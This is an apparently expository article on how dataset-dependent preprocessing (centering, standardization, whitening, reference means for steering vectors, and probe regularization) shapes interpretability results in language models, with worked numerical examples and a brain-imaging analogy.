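# Hidden assumptions in activation preprocessing: centering, scaling, whitening and ablation baselines in interpretability

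## How preprocessing statistics depend on the data

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Interpretability researchers study activations to work out what a network represents and how it computes. They usually transform the vectors first by subtracting an average, dividing by a scale, or replacing part of the network's output with a typical value. The averages and scales are computed from a dataset, so two researchers who study the same network with different datasets apply different transformations.

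In transformers, much of this work concerns the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer reads from this sum, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that interact with it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so in principle no set of coordinate axes is special.

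A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation extends further along that direction when the feature is stronger.

### Methods that start from activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. High accuracy means that the activations contain this information in a linearly readable form, but the network may not use it.

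Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. They usually compute the vector, as in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), by taking the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, such as positive and negative prompts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. In the standard form given in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), an encoder turns an activation x into a long vector a of entry strengths, a decoder turns a back into an approximation x̂, and training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The λ term penalizes using many entries at once.

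Similarity measures compare two sets of activations for matching inputs, taken from two networks, two layers or two languages. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common one, measures whether inputs that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

An ablation experiment replaces a component's output while the model runs and measures how the model's answer changes. The replacement can be zero or, in mean ablation, the component's average output over a reference population, the set of inputs the researcher treats as typical or neutral.

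### Four transformations

Here, x is an activation, μ is the mean activation over a dataset, σⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j, and S is the covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of S are the variances of the coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together.

| Step | Formula | Statistics from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | x − μ | mean |
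| Standardization | (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ for each coordinate j | mean, one standard deviation per coordinate |
| Unit normalization | x / ‖x‖ | none |
| Whitening | W(x − μ), where WᵀW = S⁻¹ | mean, full covariance matrix |

Standardization equalizes the variances of the coordinates but leaves their correlations unchanged, while whitening also removes the correlations. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, note that neither operation requires subtracting the mean. Centering is a separate decision, though it is usually done alongside them.

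Standardization also depends on the choice of axes, which conflicts with the point about rotation. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) object to standardization for language models because dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation favors a coordinate system that is arbitrary for the residual stream. In trained models, the axes are less arbitrary than this objection implies, because a few fixed coordinates carry enormous values.

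Unit normalization uses no dataset statistics, but it assumes that the length of an activation carries no information of interest. Length varies with the kind of text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports average lengths at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B ranging from 123.2 for Greek to 183.8 for Chinese. The paper also reports the length, in each language, of an "Assistant Axis", a vector meant to capture the model's assistant persona. The axis was longer for languages with a larger share of web text (rank correlation 0.904). After dividing by each language's average activation length, the correlation was 0.820, so scale accounts for only part of the pattern.

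### Means and covariances as mixtures

Suppose that a dataset contains several kinds of text. Kind g makes up a fraction π_g of the tokens and has mean activation μ_g and covariance S_g. The overall mean is a weighted average:

μ = Σ_g π_g μ_g

For the covariance, split each activation's deviation from the overall mean into two parts, x − μ = (x − μ_g) + (μ_g − μ). The part x − μ_g averages to zero within its group, so the cross terms vanish and

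S = Σ_g π_g S_g + Σ_g π_g (μ_g − μ)(μ_g − μ)ᵀ

This is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance of the group means. The group proportions π_g enter the between-group term twice, as weights and through μ. If there are two groups, with proportions π and 1 − π and means that differ by a vector δ, that term is π(1 − π)δδᵀ. Its coefficient is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for a nine-to-one split, and zero when the dataset contains only one kind of text. Changing the composition of the dataset therefore changes μ, S and every transformation built on them, even though the model's weights stay the same.

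To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose legal text has mean activation A = (10, 2, 0), medical text has B = (10, 0, 2) and everyday prose has C = (10, 0, 0). Coordinate 1 is the same for all three, coordinate 2 marks legal text and coordinate 3 marks medical text. The table shows these means after centering on two datasets, one with equal thirds and one with 80% A, 10% B and 10% C. Its last row gives the cosine similarity of the centered B and C, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

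| | Raw | Equal thirds | 80% A, 10% B, 10% C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | | (10, 0.67, 0.67) | (10, 1.6, 0.2) |
| A | (10, 2, 0) | (0, 1.33, −0.67) | (0, 0.4, −0.2) |
| B | (10, 0, 2) | (0, −0.67, 1.33) | (0, −1.6, 1.8) |
| C | (10, 0, 0) | (0, −0.67, −0.67) | (0, −1.6, −0.2) |
| Cosine of B and C | 0.98 | −0.32 | 0.57 |

In the mostly legal dataset, A is close to the center and looks almost featureless, while C, which carries neither marker, is at −1.6 on the legal coordinate. B and C look related here, although they look opposed in the other dataset. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that medical and everyday text share a feature, but they share only the fact that neither is legal text.

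The scales also change with the dataset. In the balanced dataset, between-group variance is 0.89 on both marker coordinates. In the skewed dataset, it is 0.64 on the legal coordinate and 0.36 on the medical one. If spread within the groups is small, standardization scales the two markers similarly in the balanced data but stretches the medical marker more than the legal one in the skewed data.

Real activations have much of this group structure. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) group activations by token type, so that every occurrence of "October" falls into one group. With all coordinates weighted equally, token type accounted for 90% of the variance at GPT-2's input and about 25% by layer 11. In Gemma-2, the share fell from 85% near the input to about 15% in the deep layers. Covariance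 early in the network therefore depends largely on which words the corpus contains and how often they appear. In deeper layers it depends less on vocabulary, though other groupings, such as topic or language, may still matter. Groups can also be modeled without labels. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of regions, each with its own center and directions of variation.

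### The common offset

In nearly every language model, activations at a given layer share a large vector, the common offset, and differ from one another by comparatively little. Coordinate 1 in the example represents this offset. Adler and colleagues measured it by averaging the mean activations of the 1,000 most frequent token types. In GPT-2, the length of this overall centroid is 2.4 at the input, 35 at layer 1 and 379 at layer 12. In Gemma-2, it grows from 25 at the input to 424 at the last layer.

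In GPT-2, the spread around the centroid grows more slowly than the offset. The distance from a typical token type to the centroid is about 0.8 times the offset's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the end. In Gemma-2 this ratio starts at 3, so there is hardly any shared cone at the input, and settles between 0.6 and 0.7 in the deeper layers. If two activations each deviate from the offset by r times its length, in directions unrelated to the offset and to each other, their cosine is roughly 1/(1 + r²). That gives 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3, even though the two activations share only the offset.

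Even this measurement depends on the choice of reference population. The centroid counts each of the 1,000 types once, so "the" weighs no more than a word that makes up one ten-thousandth of the corpus. Adler and colleagues instead weighted types by occurrence for their variance split. Both weightings are reasonable, and they give different values of μ.

The tendency of activations to point in similar directions is called anisotropy, and the common offset is one cause of it. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found that the average cosine between random pairs of activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across 21 models, at the layers where languages mixed most. Brzozowski and Chung found a milder case in a small model, Pythia-160m. They clustered its layer-6 activations and found an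 average cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centers, which centering reduced to 0.002. They compare uncentered activations to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few other directions that encode word frequency more than meaning, and they proposed subtracting both (as recounted in Shravan, 2026, *Kronecker Embeddings*). Centering has since become routine, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites the large common mean as a reason for centering its probe inputs.

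### Massive activations and the first principal component

The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which centered activations vary most. It is easily confused with the common offset, which is the mean of the activations rather than a property of their covariance. The difference shows in a comparison by Holmström and colleagues, where OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but covering 98% of the variance takes 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B. Without centering, a large mean dominates the leading direction, because the average of xxᵀ equals S + μμᵀ, where S is the covariance and μ is the mean. Some methods use this uncentered matrix. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, gives the example of ROME, a 2022 technique for editing facts in a model.

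Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates and mostly at a few token positions, can produce a dominant PC1 almost by themselves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report that these values often exceed ordinary ones by several orders of magnitude, appear only in intermediate layers, and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found them mainly on the first token of the input or on delimiters such as punctuation.

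The mixture formulas show how a few tokens can dominate the mean and standard deviation. If one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of every input and 0 everywhere else, its mean is about 2 and its standard deviation about 44 with inputs of 512 tokens. With inputs of 32 tokens, the mean is about 31 and the standard deviation about 174, so the change in length alone raises the standard deviation about fourfold. Dropping the first tokens from the dataset makes both statistics zero. The proportion of such tokens also affects the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn.

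The effect of equalizing the coordinates also varies. Adler and colleagues measured the share of variance due to token type at GPT-2's input and found that equal weighting raised it from 40% to 90%, because a few huge coordinates had pulled the unweighted share down. At layer 4 of Gemma-2, equal weighting lowered the share from 52% to 32%, because the large coordinates in that model help distinguish token types.

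### Removing and creating a feature

A preprocessing step removes a feature when the feature is constant across the data or confounded with what the step subtracts. In the example, coordinate 1 is 10 for every group, so the mean is 10 and every centered value is 0. If that coordinate encodes "this text is in English" and the dataset is all English, the centered activations no longer indicate that the text is English. Replacing a tenth of the dataset with non-English text that has 0 in coordinate 1 lowers the mean to 9 and restores the feature, with centered values of 1 for English text and −9 for the rest.

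Confounding is harder to notice. If all the long documents in a dataset are legal texts, a researcher who subtracts the legal direction to control for topic may also remove information about document length.

Whether a preprocessing step effectively removes information depends on the method applied afterward. Anyone who keeps μ, σ and an invertible W can undo centering, standardization and whitening, and a probe with a bias term can absorb a shift of the origin. But these steps can still change the results of a method that relies on lengths, angles or variances. Other steps discard information outright. Unit normalization discards length, and projection onto the leading principal components discards all variation outside them. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a text. At layers where two components covered 98% of the variance, probes on those components did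 no better than chance, while probes on what remained after removing them reached 96–99% accuracy.

A preprocessing step creates a feature when the same result would appear in data that lacks the feature. The similarity between B and C in the skewed dataset is an example, since any two groups without the legal marker would have shown some similarity. One can check for this by running the same procedure on data that lacks the feature.

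Omitting a preprocessing step can also create a feature. Brzozowski and Chung examined a claim that certain sparse autoencoders learn the same dictionary on every training run. They pointed out that any two dictionaries whose entries stay near an uncentered mean will score as similar by angle, whatever the entries encode. Using raw activations also introduces an assumption, because it treats the zero vector as typical even though a large common offset puts real activations far from zero.

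Centering does not always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests how well the geometry of a model's activations for 169 demographic profiles matches survey data about the same groups. Subtracting the mean activation over all 169 profiles raised the correlation across all pairs of profiles from 0.185 to 0.301. But it lowered the correlation within each of the three profile types for which the comparison was run, for example from 0.455 to 0.375. The study's question concerned pairs of the same type, and the study kept the uncentered activations.

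## Subtracting a mean to make a steering vector

A researcher who has examples of a behavior can average a model's activations on them and use that average as a steering vector. Most of the average, however, is the common offset, which every activation already contains. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, therefore subtracted a second average, taken over a sample of text like the model's training data. They justified this with a simple model of an activation:

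x = αf + b + v

Each activation is modeled as αf + b + v, where f is the direction for the behavior, α is how strongly the activation expresses it, b is the common offset, and v is everything else, treated as noise. If v averages to zero over the examples, their mean activation approaches ᾱf + b, where ᾱ is the average strength. Subtracting b leaves ᾱf.

Nobody can observe b directly, so the method uses the mean of the training sample, μ_ref, in its place. The result is

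ᾱf + (b − μ_ref)

which equals ᾱf only if μ_ref = b. If μ_ref differs from b by a multiple of f, the vector still lies along f but has a different length. Any other difference turns it away from f.

The equation also leaves b undefined until someone chooses a population. Adding a constant to b and subtracting it from every v changes none of the activations, so b has a definite value only relative to some set of texts over which v averages to zero. Suppose the examples contain other features that average to c_T, and the reference texts express f with average strength α_R and contain other features that average to c_R. Subtracting the two means gives

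(ᾱ − α_R)f + (c_T − c_R)

Subtracting any reference mean cancels the offset, provided that both sets of activations come from the same layer of the same model. But to isolate f, the reference must match the examples in everything except the behavior, and a broad sample of training text rarely does.

### Results on early models

Jorgensen and colleagues tested the method on models from GPT-2 Small to GPT-NeoX-20B, all small or old by current standards. In one test, they averaged GPT-2 XL's activations at layer 29 over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then listed the tokens whose output vectors had the largest inner products with each average. Without centering, the top five tokens were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centering, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction list included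 "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

They also tested function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, average accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centering and 29.2% without it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French.

One reason uncentered vectors steer poorly may be that they add b along with f. Transformers rescale an activation before each layer processes it, so the effect of f depends on its size relative to the rest of the activation. Adding λ times the uncentered mean to an activation near b gives about (1 + λ)b + λᾱf. The strength of f relative to b is then ᾱλ/(1 + λ), which cannot exceed ᾱ, the average strength of f in the examples. If we add only λᾱf, the relative strength has no such limit.

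Anisotropy cannot fully explain why centering helps, because centering did not improve accuracy at every layer of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected the largest gains in the most anisotropic layers, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where centering helped.

Centering on a broad mean can also leave unwanted features in the vector. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), a blog post, showed this with a vector made from sports stories. With a general mean subtracted, the vector's top tokens included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which suit dramatic writing as much as sport. Subtracting the mean of stories from several genres instead gave "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The story mean is probably further from b than the general mean, because it contains features that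 stories have in common, but subtracting it works better here because the sports stories contain those features too.

### How the reference changes length and direction

Suppose that a share π of the reference population shows the target behavior, with the same mean activation μ₊ as the examples, and that the rest has mean μ₋. Then

μ_ref = πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋

μ₊ − μ_ref = (1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The vector points in the same direction as the difference between the mean activations of texts with and without the behavior, but it is 1 − π times as long.

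*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the mean of the full dataset, including the target examples, as a common shortcut when there are no matched counterexamples. This shortens the vector for a behavior present in 10% of the samples by 10%, and the vector for one present in 60% by 60%. If both full-length vectors had the same effect, and effect grew in proportion to length, the rarer behavior would appear 2.25 times as steerable at the same multiplier. Rescaling all vectors to the same length avoids this problem.

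The shrinkage can be much larger when the reference is a small set. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) studies how adding paraphrases of one option affects models that choose among answer options. With four options and five paraphrases of one of them, six of the nine vectors are nearly identical, so π is 2/3. After the mean of the nine is subtracted, the repeated option's vector is only a third of the difference between that option and the average of the other three. Each of the other three gains a component of minus two-thirds of that difference, which makes them look more alike. To avoid this, the paper subtracts a fixed mean computed over a separate corpus of options, which does not change when duplicates are added.

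Other features in the reference population change the vector's direction. The table shows the steering vector for legal text under four references, using the earlier example of legal text A = (10, 2, 0), medical text B = (10, 0, 2) and everyday prose C = (10, 0, 0).

| Reference population | A minus the reference mean | Length | Angle from the legal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All C | (0, 2, 0) | 2.00 | 0° |
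| 50% A, 50% C | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0° |
| Equal thirds | (0, 1.33, −0.67) | 1.49 | 27° |
| 90% B, 10% C | (0, 2, −1.8) | 2.69 | 42° |

With the mostly medical reference, the vector pushes the model away from medical text almost as strongly as toward legal text. Someone who tested it only on everyday prompts might never notice this.

Unless "Love" and "Hate" lie at opposite ends of one direction, subtracting activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" gives a vector that means both "more love" and "less hate", which is sometimes what a researcher wants. As ojorgensen points out, this subtraction removes the offset but also adds a second feature, which makes it hard to tell which of these affects the model's behavior.

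The mean also depends on how much weight each example gets. *How to get the best and fairest performance* (2026), which steers speech-recognition models toward particular groups of speakers, averages each speaker's recordings first and then averages over speakers. Otherwise, a few people with many recordings could dominate the group's mean. Averages over all tokens have the same weakness, since long texts count for more than short ones.

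### Opposition created by centering

Centering can make unrelated groups look opposed. Suppose that, apart from the common offset, K groups have mean vectors g₁, …, g_K that are orthogonal and all of length r. Their equal-weight average ḡ satisfies g_k · ḡ = r²/K and ‖ḡ‖² = r²/K. For two different groups j and k, centering gives

(g_j − ḡ) · (g_k − ḡ) = 0 − r²/K − r²/K + r²/K = −r²/K

‖g_k − ḡ‖² = r² − 2r²/K + r²/K = r²(K − 1)/K

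so the cosine between any two centered means is −1/(K − 1). Two unrelated groups become exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. Three groups have cosines of −0.5, and eleven have cosines of −0.1.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves a more general result. Centered vectors sum to zero, so if all K have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever their original arrangement. Individual pairs can have cosines above or below that average. With unequal group sizes and a weighted mean, the result holds only approximately. An average cosine near this value is therefore almost no evidence of what a network has learned. The paper withdraws evidence from an earlier report by the same authors, which had treated such an average as a sign that the network had learned to spread its class vectors evenly.

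Brzozowski and Chung also found that centering reduced the average cosine between cluster centers in DINOv2, a vision model, from 0.298 to −0.001. This drop is good evidence that the centers shared a large offset. They describe the centered values as consistent with an even spread of centers around the origin, but the near-zero average is weak evidence of an even spread, because with many clusters, centering forces the average close to zero for almost any arrangement.

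A large K does not remove the problem, because concepts often come in clusters. Suppose half of a long list of emotion words share a "pleasant" component, the other half share an "unpleasant" one, and each word also has a component of its own. All these components are orthogonal and have length 1. Before centering, the cosine is 0.5 within each half and 0 between the halves. Centering replaces the two shared components with vectors of opposite sign and squared length 0.5, while the individual components barely change. The cosines become about 0.33 within each half and −0.33 between them. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions now look opposed, although the model in this example represents them along orthogonal directions.

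### A precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have debated the same algebra since 2009. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygenation over time in thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels. Breathing and other bodily processes affect the whole brain at once, so many researchers average the signal over all voxels and use regression to remove this "global signal" from each one. A prominent 2005 study used this step and reported that the resting brain contains two networks whose activity moves in opposite directions.

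Murphy, Birn and colleagues argued in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that the regression had probably produced the negative correlations. The global signal is the average of all the voxels, so the regression coefficients average to 1 and the residuals sum to zero at every moment. The dot products of any voxel's residual x₁ with all the other residuals must then add up to −‖x₁‖², so some of them must be negative if x₁ varies at all. The same argument applies to centered concept vectors, with concepts in place of voxels and coordinates in place of moments.

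The paper concludes that the correlations with x₁ must also sum to zero or less. This follows exactly only if the voxels have equal variance, because a correlation divides each dot product by the two standard deviations. In simulations, two time series always ended up with a correlation of −1. With three, the first series' correlations with the other two summed to −1.02 on average, close to the −1 that the formula gives for three groups (−0.5 for each correlation).

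The researchers then scanned twelve resting adults and measured correlations with a region at the back of the brain that is more active at rest. Before regression, at most 0.59% of any participant's voxels had a clearly negative correlation with that region, compared with an average of 5.1% afterward. In another experiment, eight people viewed a flashing checkerboard while holding their breath on various schedules. The correlation between the global signal and the visual task almost perfectly predicted how much regression changed the measured response (r = 0.98). As with the factor 1 − π, subtracting the average removes more of a signal when the average contains more of it.

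Michael Fox and colleagues, who defended global signal regression in 2009, accepted the algebra but replied that it could not account for several characteristics of the opposed networks. They added that the regression made correlations match known anatomy better. In *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, Murphy and Fox (2017) set out what the two sides agreed on. The mathematics requires positive and negative values that average to zero within each person, but it does not determine which regions are negative or whether the same regions are negative in different people. Some studies had also found opposed networks without global signal regression. Murphy and Fox concluded that no processing method reveals the brain's "true" organization, and that the right choice depends on what a study is trying to predict.

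Besides shifting correlations between brain regions downward, global signal regression can change their rank order and reverse the direction of differences between groups. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) found this reordering and reversal when they compared people with autism spectrum disorder with matched controls in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*.

Negative cosines between activations after centering are weak evidence that the concepts are opposed. The evidence is stronger if the same concepts still have negative cosines when the reference population changes, or if the pattern of cosines predicts something measured independently.

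### Choosing what to subtract

A paired contrast uses two versions of each input, one with the behavior and one without, and averages the differences between their activations. The offset cancels within every pair, along with topic, length and format if the two versions share them. This is the most controlled of the common choices, but it requires a suitable opposite, which is obvious for "loving" but not for "fantasy".

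Subtracting one mean from another also keeps any accidental difference between the two sets of examples. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built by subtracting activations on failures from activations on successes, in a task where the model judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. On the contradiction items, the models almost always answered "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed. The difference therefore captures a preference for one answer over the other, which need not reflect better reasoning. Steering with a vector from the first principal component of these differences reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%. One proposed remedy is to balance the successes and failures by class before subtracting.

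Subtracting the mean of a broad corpus works for any target because it doesn't require an opposite concept. But the vector then keeps every difference between the target texts and the corpus, not just the intended one. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, make a vector from biomedical questions and use general instruction-following data as the reference, so that generic assistant behavior cancels out. They still find several concepts mixed in such vectors, and train a sparse autoencoder to separate them.

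If a study compares many related concepts, it can subtract the mean over all of them. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compares this with other choices for 136 mathematical concepts in four models. When the reference was a single corpus, either non-mathematical text or general mathematics, the average cosine between concept vectors was 0.68–0.84. Vectors built against non-mathematical text largely pointed in a shared "mathematics" direction, and their average cosine with it was 0.71–0.74. Subtracting the mean over all the concepts brought the average cosine between them to 0.00, but this follows from the algebra for this many vectors of similar length. This choice also separated the concepts best in every model, and best distinguished a concept's parents from unrelated structures, which is better evidence for it.

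Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used the same approach to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They averaged each story's residual-stream activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Because every emotion appears with the same topics, differences in topic should largely cancel.

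They also removed variation that they considered unrelated to emotion. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the leading principal components that together explained 50% of the variance, and projected those components out of every emotion vector. This assumes that the main ways neutral text varies carry little emotional information. The main results do not seem to depend on this assumption, since the qualitative findings also held for the unprojected vectors. However, this step makes exact replication harder because the original study did not publish its neutral transcripts. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the same steps to a Gemma model but had to construct its own neutral corpus.

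In the Claude study, the vectors for emotions such as joy and sadness had negative cosines with each other. Centering alone could produce this pattern, as the clusters in the earlier example show. But centering does not determine which emotions fall on which side. Here the arrangement matched independent human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the first principal component of the emotion vectors. Adding the "blissful" vector also made the model prefer the steered activities more, while adding "hostile" made it prefer them less. These results support a real difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but they do not establish that the model represents them as opposite directions relative to neutral text.

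The choice of reference also limits what these vectors can measure. The 171 vectors sum to zero, and projecting the same components out of each one preserves that. Their dot products with any activation therefore also sum to zero. If a passage raised every emotion equally, the dot products would not change. The vectors can measure whether a passage is more joyful than sad, but a researcher would need a neutral reference to measure whether it is emotional at all.

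The mean also depends on which emotion words are on the list. If more of them are unpleasant than pleasant, the mean moves toward the unpleasant side, and subtracting it makes a mild emotion such as calm look more pleasant than it would with a balanced list.

### Chat templates and the shared shift

Some studies subtract one model's activations from another's to see what training changed. Chat models usually receive input in a template that marks the user's and assistant's turns, while their base models usually receive plain text. If the inputs differ in this way, the difference in activations reflects formatting as well as training.

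In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured the effect of mismatched prompt formatting on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For each of 200 safety-related prompts, he subtracted the base model's activation from the tuned model's. He then calculated the effective rank of these differences, the number of components needed to capture 95% of their total squared size. When only the tuned model received the chat template, the effective rank was higher than when both models received it, by a factor of 3.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.0 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Mismatched formatting would have made the effect of training look considerably more complex than it was.

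Centering changed the result even more. With matched templates, the effective rank rose from 12–17 to about 76–80 after Nakamura subtracted the average difference over all prompts. To see how this can happen, suppose the average difference accounts for 94% of the total squared size, and the other 6% is spread evenly over 80 further directions. The average and 14 of those directions are enough to reach 95%, so the effective rank is 15. Once the average is subtracted, reaching 95% of what remains takes 76 directions.

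Both figures describe the same model. The lower one counts the directions needed to describe the whole change, which is mostly the same for all the prompts. The higher one counts those needed to describe how the change differs from prompt to prompt. A study that reports only one figure should specify whether it subtracted the mean, because "training changes a few directions" and "training changes dozens of directions" can both come from the same data.

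### Predicting whether a steering vector will work

Steering vectors work well for some behaviors and poorly for others, partly because of the data used to build them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested paired contrasts on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within pairs pointed in similar directions and the activations with and without the behavior were well separated along the steering vector. Braun attributes the unreliability to some behaviors being too complex for a single direction to represent. Changing the type of prompt used to build a vector changed its direction but had little effect on its overall performance.

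Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They built each vector from half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. Their measure of steerability was how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the vector's multiplier. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

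‖δ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

δ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the behavior, and each trace is the sum of the variances of all coordinates within one set. The measure's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. It was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Agreement between each pair's difference and the average difference predicted steerability nearly as well.

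To investigate why, they created artificial activations with a known feature direction. The estimated vector matched the true direction more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests that steering often fails because the data give a poor estimate of the direction, although the results on real models are only correlations. Those datasets were also all multiple-choice, so it is less clear how well the ratio predicts steering in free-form writing.

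In the artificial data, however, every feature except the target had the same distribution in both sets. Real contrasts may not meet that condition, and the ratio can then mislead. If the variances within each kind of text add up to 1 in the legal and medical example, comparing legal text with everyday prose gives a ratio of 4/2 = 2. Replacing the reference with 90% medical text and 10% everyday prose raises the numerator to 7.24 and adds 0.36 to the reference's variance. The ratio improves to 7.24/2.36, or about 3.1, even though the vector is now 42 degrees away from the legal direction. A low ratio is therefore a useful warning that a vector may not work, but a high ratio shows only that the two sets of activations differ clearly, and they may differ in something other than the intended behavior.

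## Standardizing activations before training a probe

Changing the reference mean changes a steering vector but can leave a probe's predictions unchanged. A linear probe computes a score wᵀx + b and answers "true" when the score is positive. If we replace every activation x with z = Ax + c, where A is any invertible matrix, the weights v = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the intercept b − vᵀc give every input the same score as before. Centering, standardization and whitening all have this form, so they do not affect how well a linear probe with an intercept can fit its training data. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) makes this point about standardization but standardizes its activations anyway, because uneven scales can make the optimization harder and comparisons between layers less reliable.

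The predictions also stay the same if only one probe fits the data best, but often many fit equally well. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) fits probes to 480 activations with 2,560 coordinates each. When coordinates outnumber examples like this, infinitely many planes usually separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The usual way to choose among them is an L2 penalty, λΣⱼwⱼ², which favors small weights. The size of a weight depends on the units of its coordinate, so scaling affects which plane the penalty favors.

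### What a weight penalty assumes

Because standardization divides coordinate j by σⱼ, a weight vⱼ on the standardized coordinate has the same effect as a weight wⱼ = vⱼ/σⱼ on the original one. The intercept absorbs the subtracted mean. In terms of the original weights, the penalty is therefore

λ Σⱼ vⱼ² = λ Σⱼ σⱼ²wⱼ²

An L2 penalty works like a prior belief that every weight is probably near zero, with equal uncertainty about each. This amounts to assuming that a change of one unit matters about equally in every coordinate if the activations are raw, or that a change of one standard deviation does if they are standardized.

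Suppose two coordinates separate the classes equally well, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 0.1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the first needs a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 10. On raw activations, these weights incur penalties of 0.01λ and 100λ, so the probe relies almost entirely on the first coordinate. After standardization, both need a weight of 1 and incur the same penalty. Without standardization, high-variance coordinates would dominate the probe, while low-variance coordinates would incur most of the penalty. *Temporal Preference Concepts* standardizes for this reason, although it says, not quite correctly, that high-variance coordinates would dominate the penalty.

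Standardizing helps if the feature lies in coordinates with little variance, and hurts if those coordinates contain mostly noise. It also makes the prior depend on the composition of the dataset. In the earlier example of a massive activation, shortening the inputs from 512 to 32 tokens raised one coordinate's standard deviation about fourfold. If a researcher computes σ over all tokens, the same weight on that coordinate then incurs about 16 times the penalty, even though the model has not changed.

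Binary features show the same dependence. A coordinate that is 1 in a share q of texts and 0 in the rest has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for q = 0.5 and about 0.01 for q = 0.01. After standardization, a weight on the rare feature incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty for the same weight on the common one. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) argues that binary features have no obviously correct scale, and that people usually choose one for computational convenience or by convention. On real datasets, two common choices led the lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of weights, to select different features.

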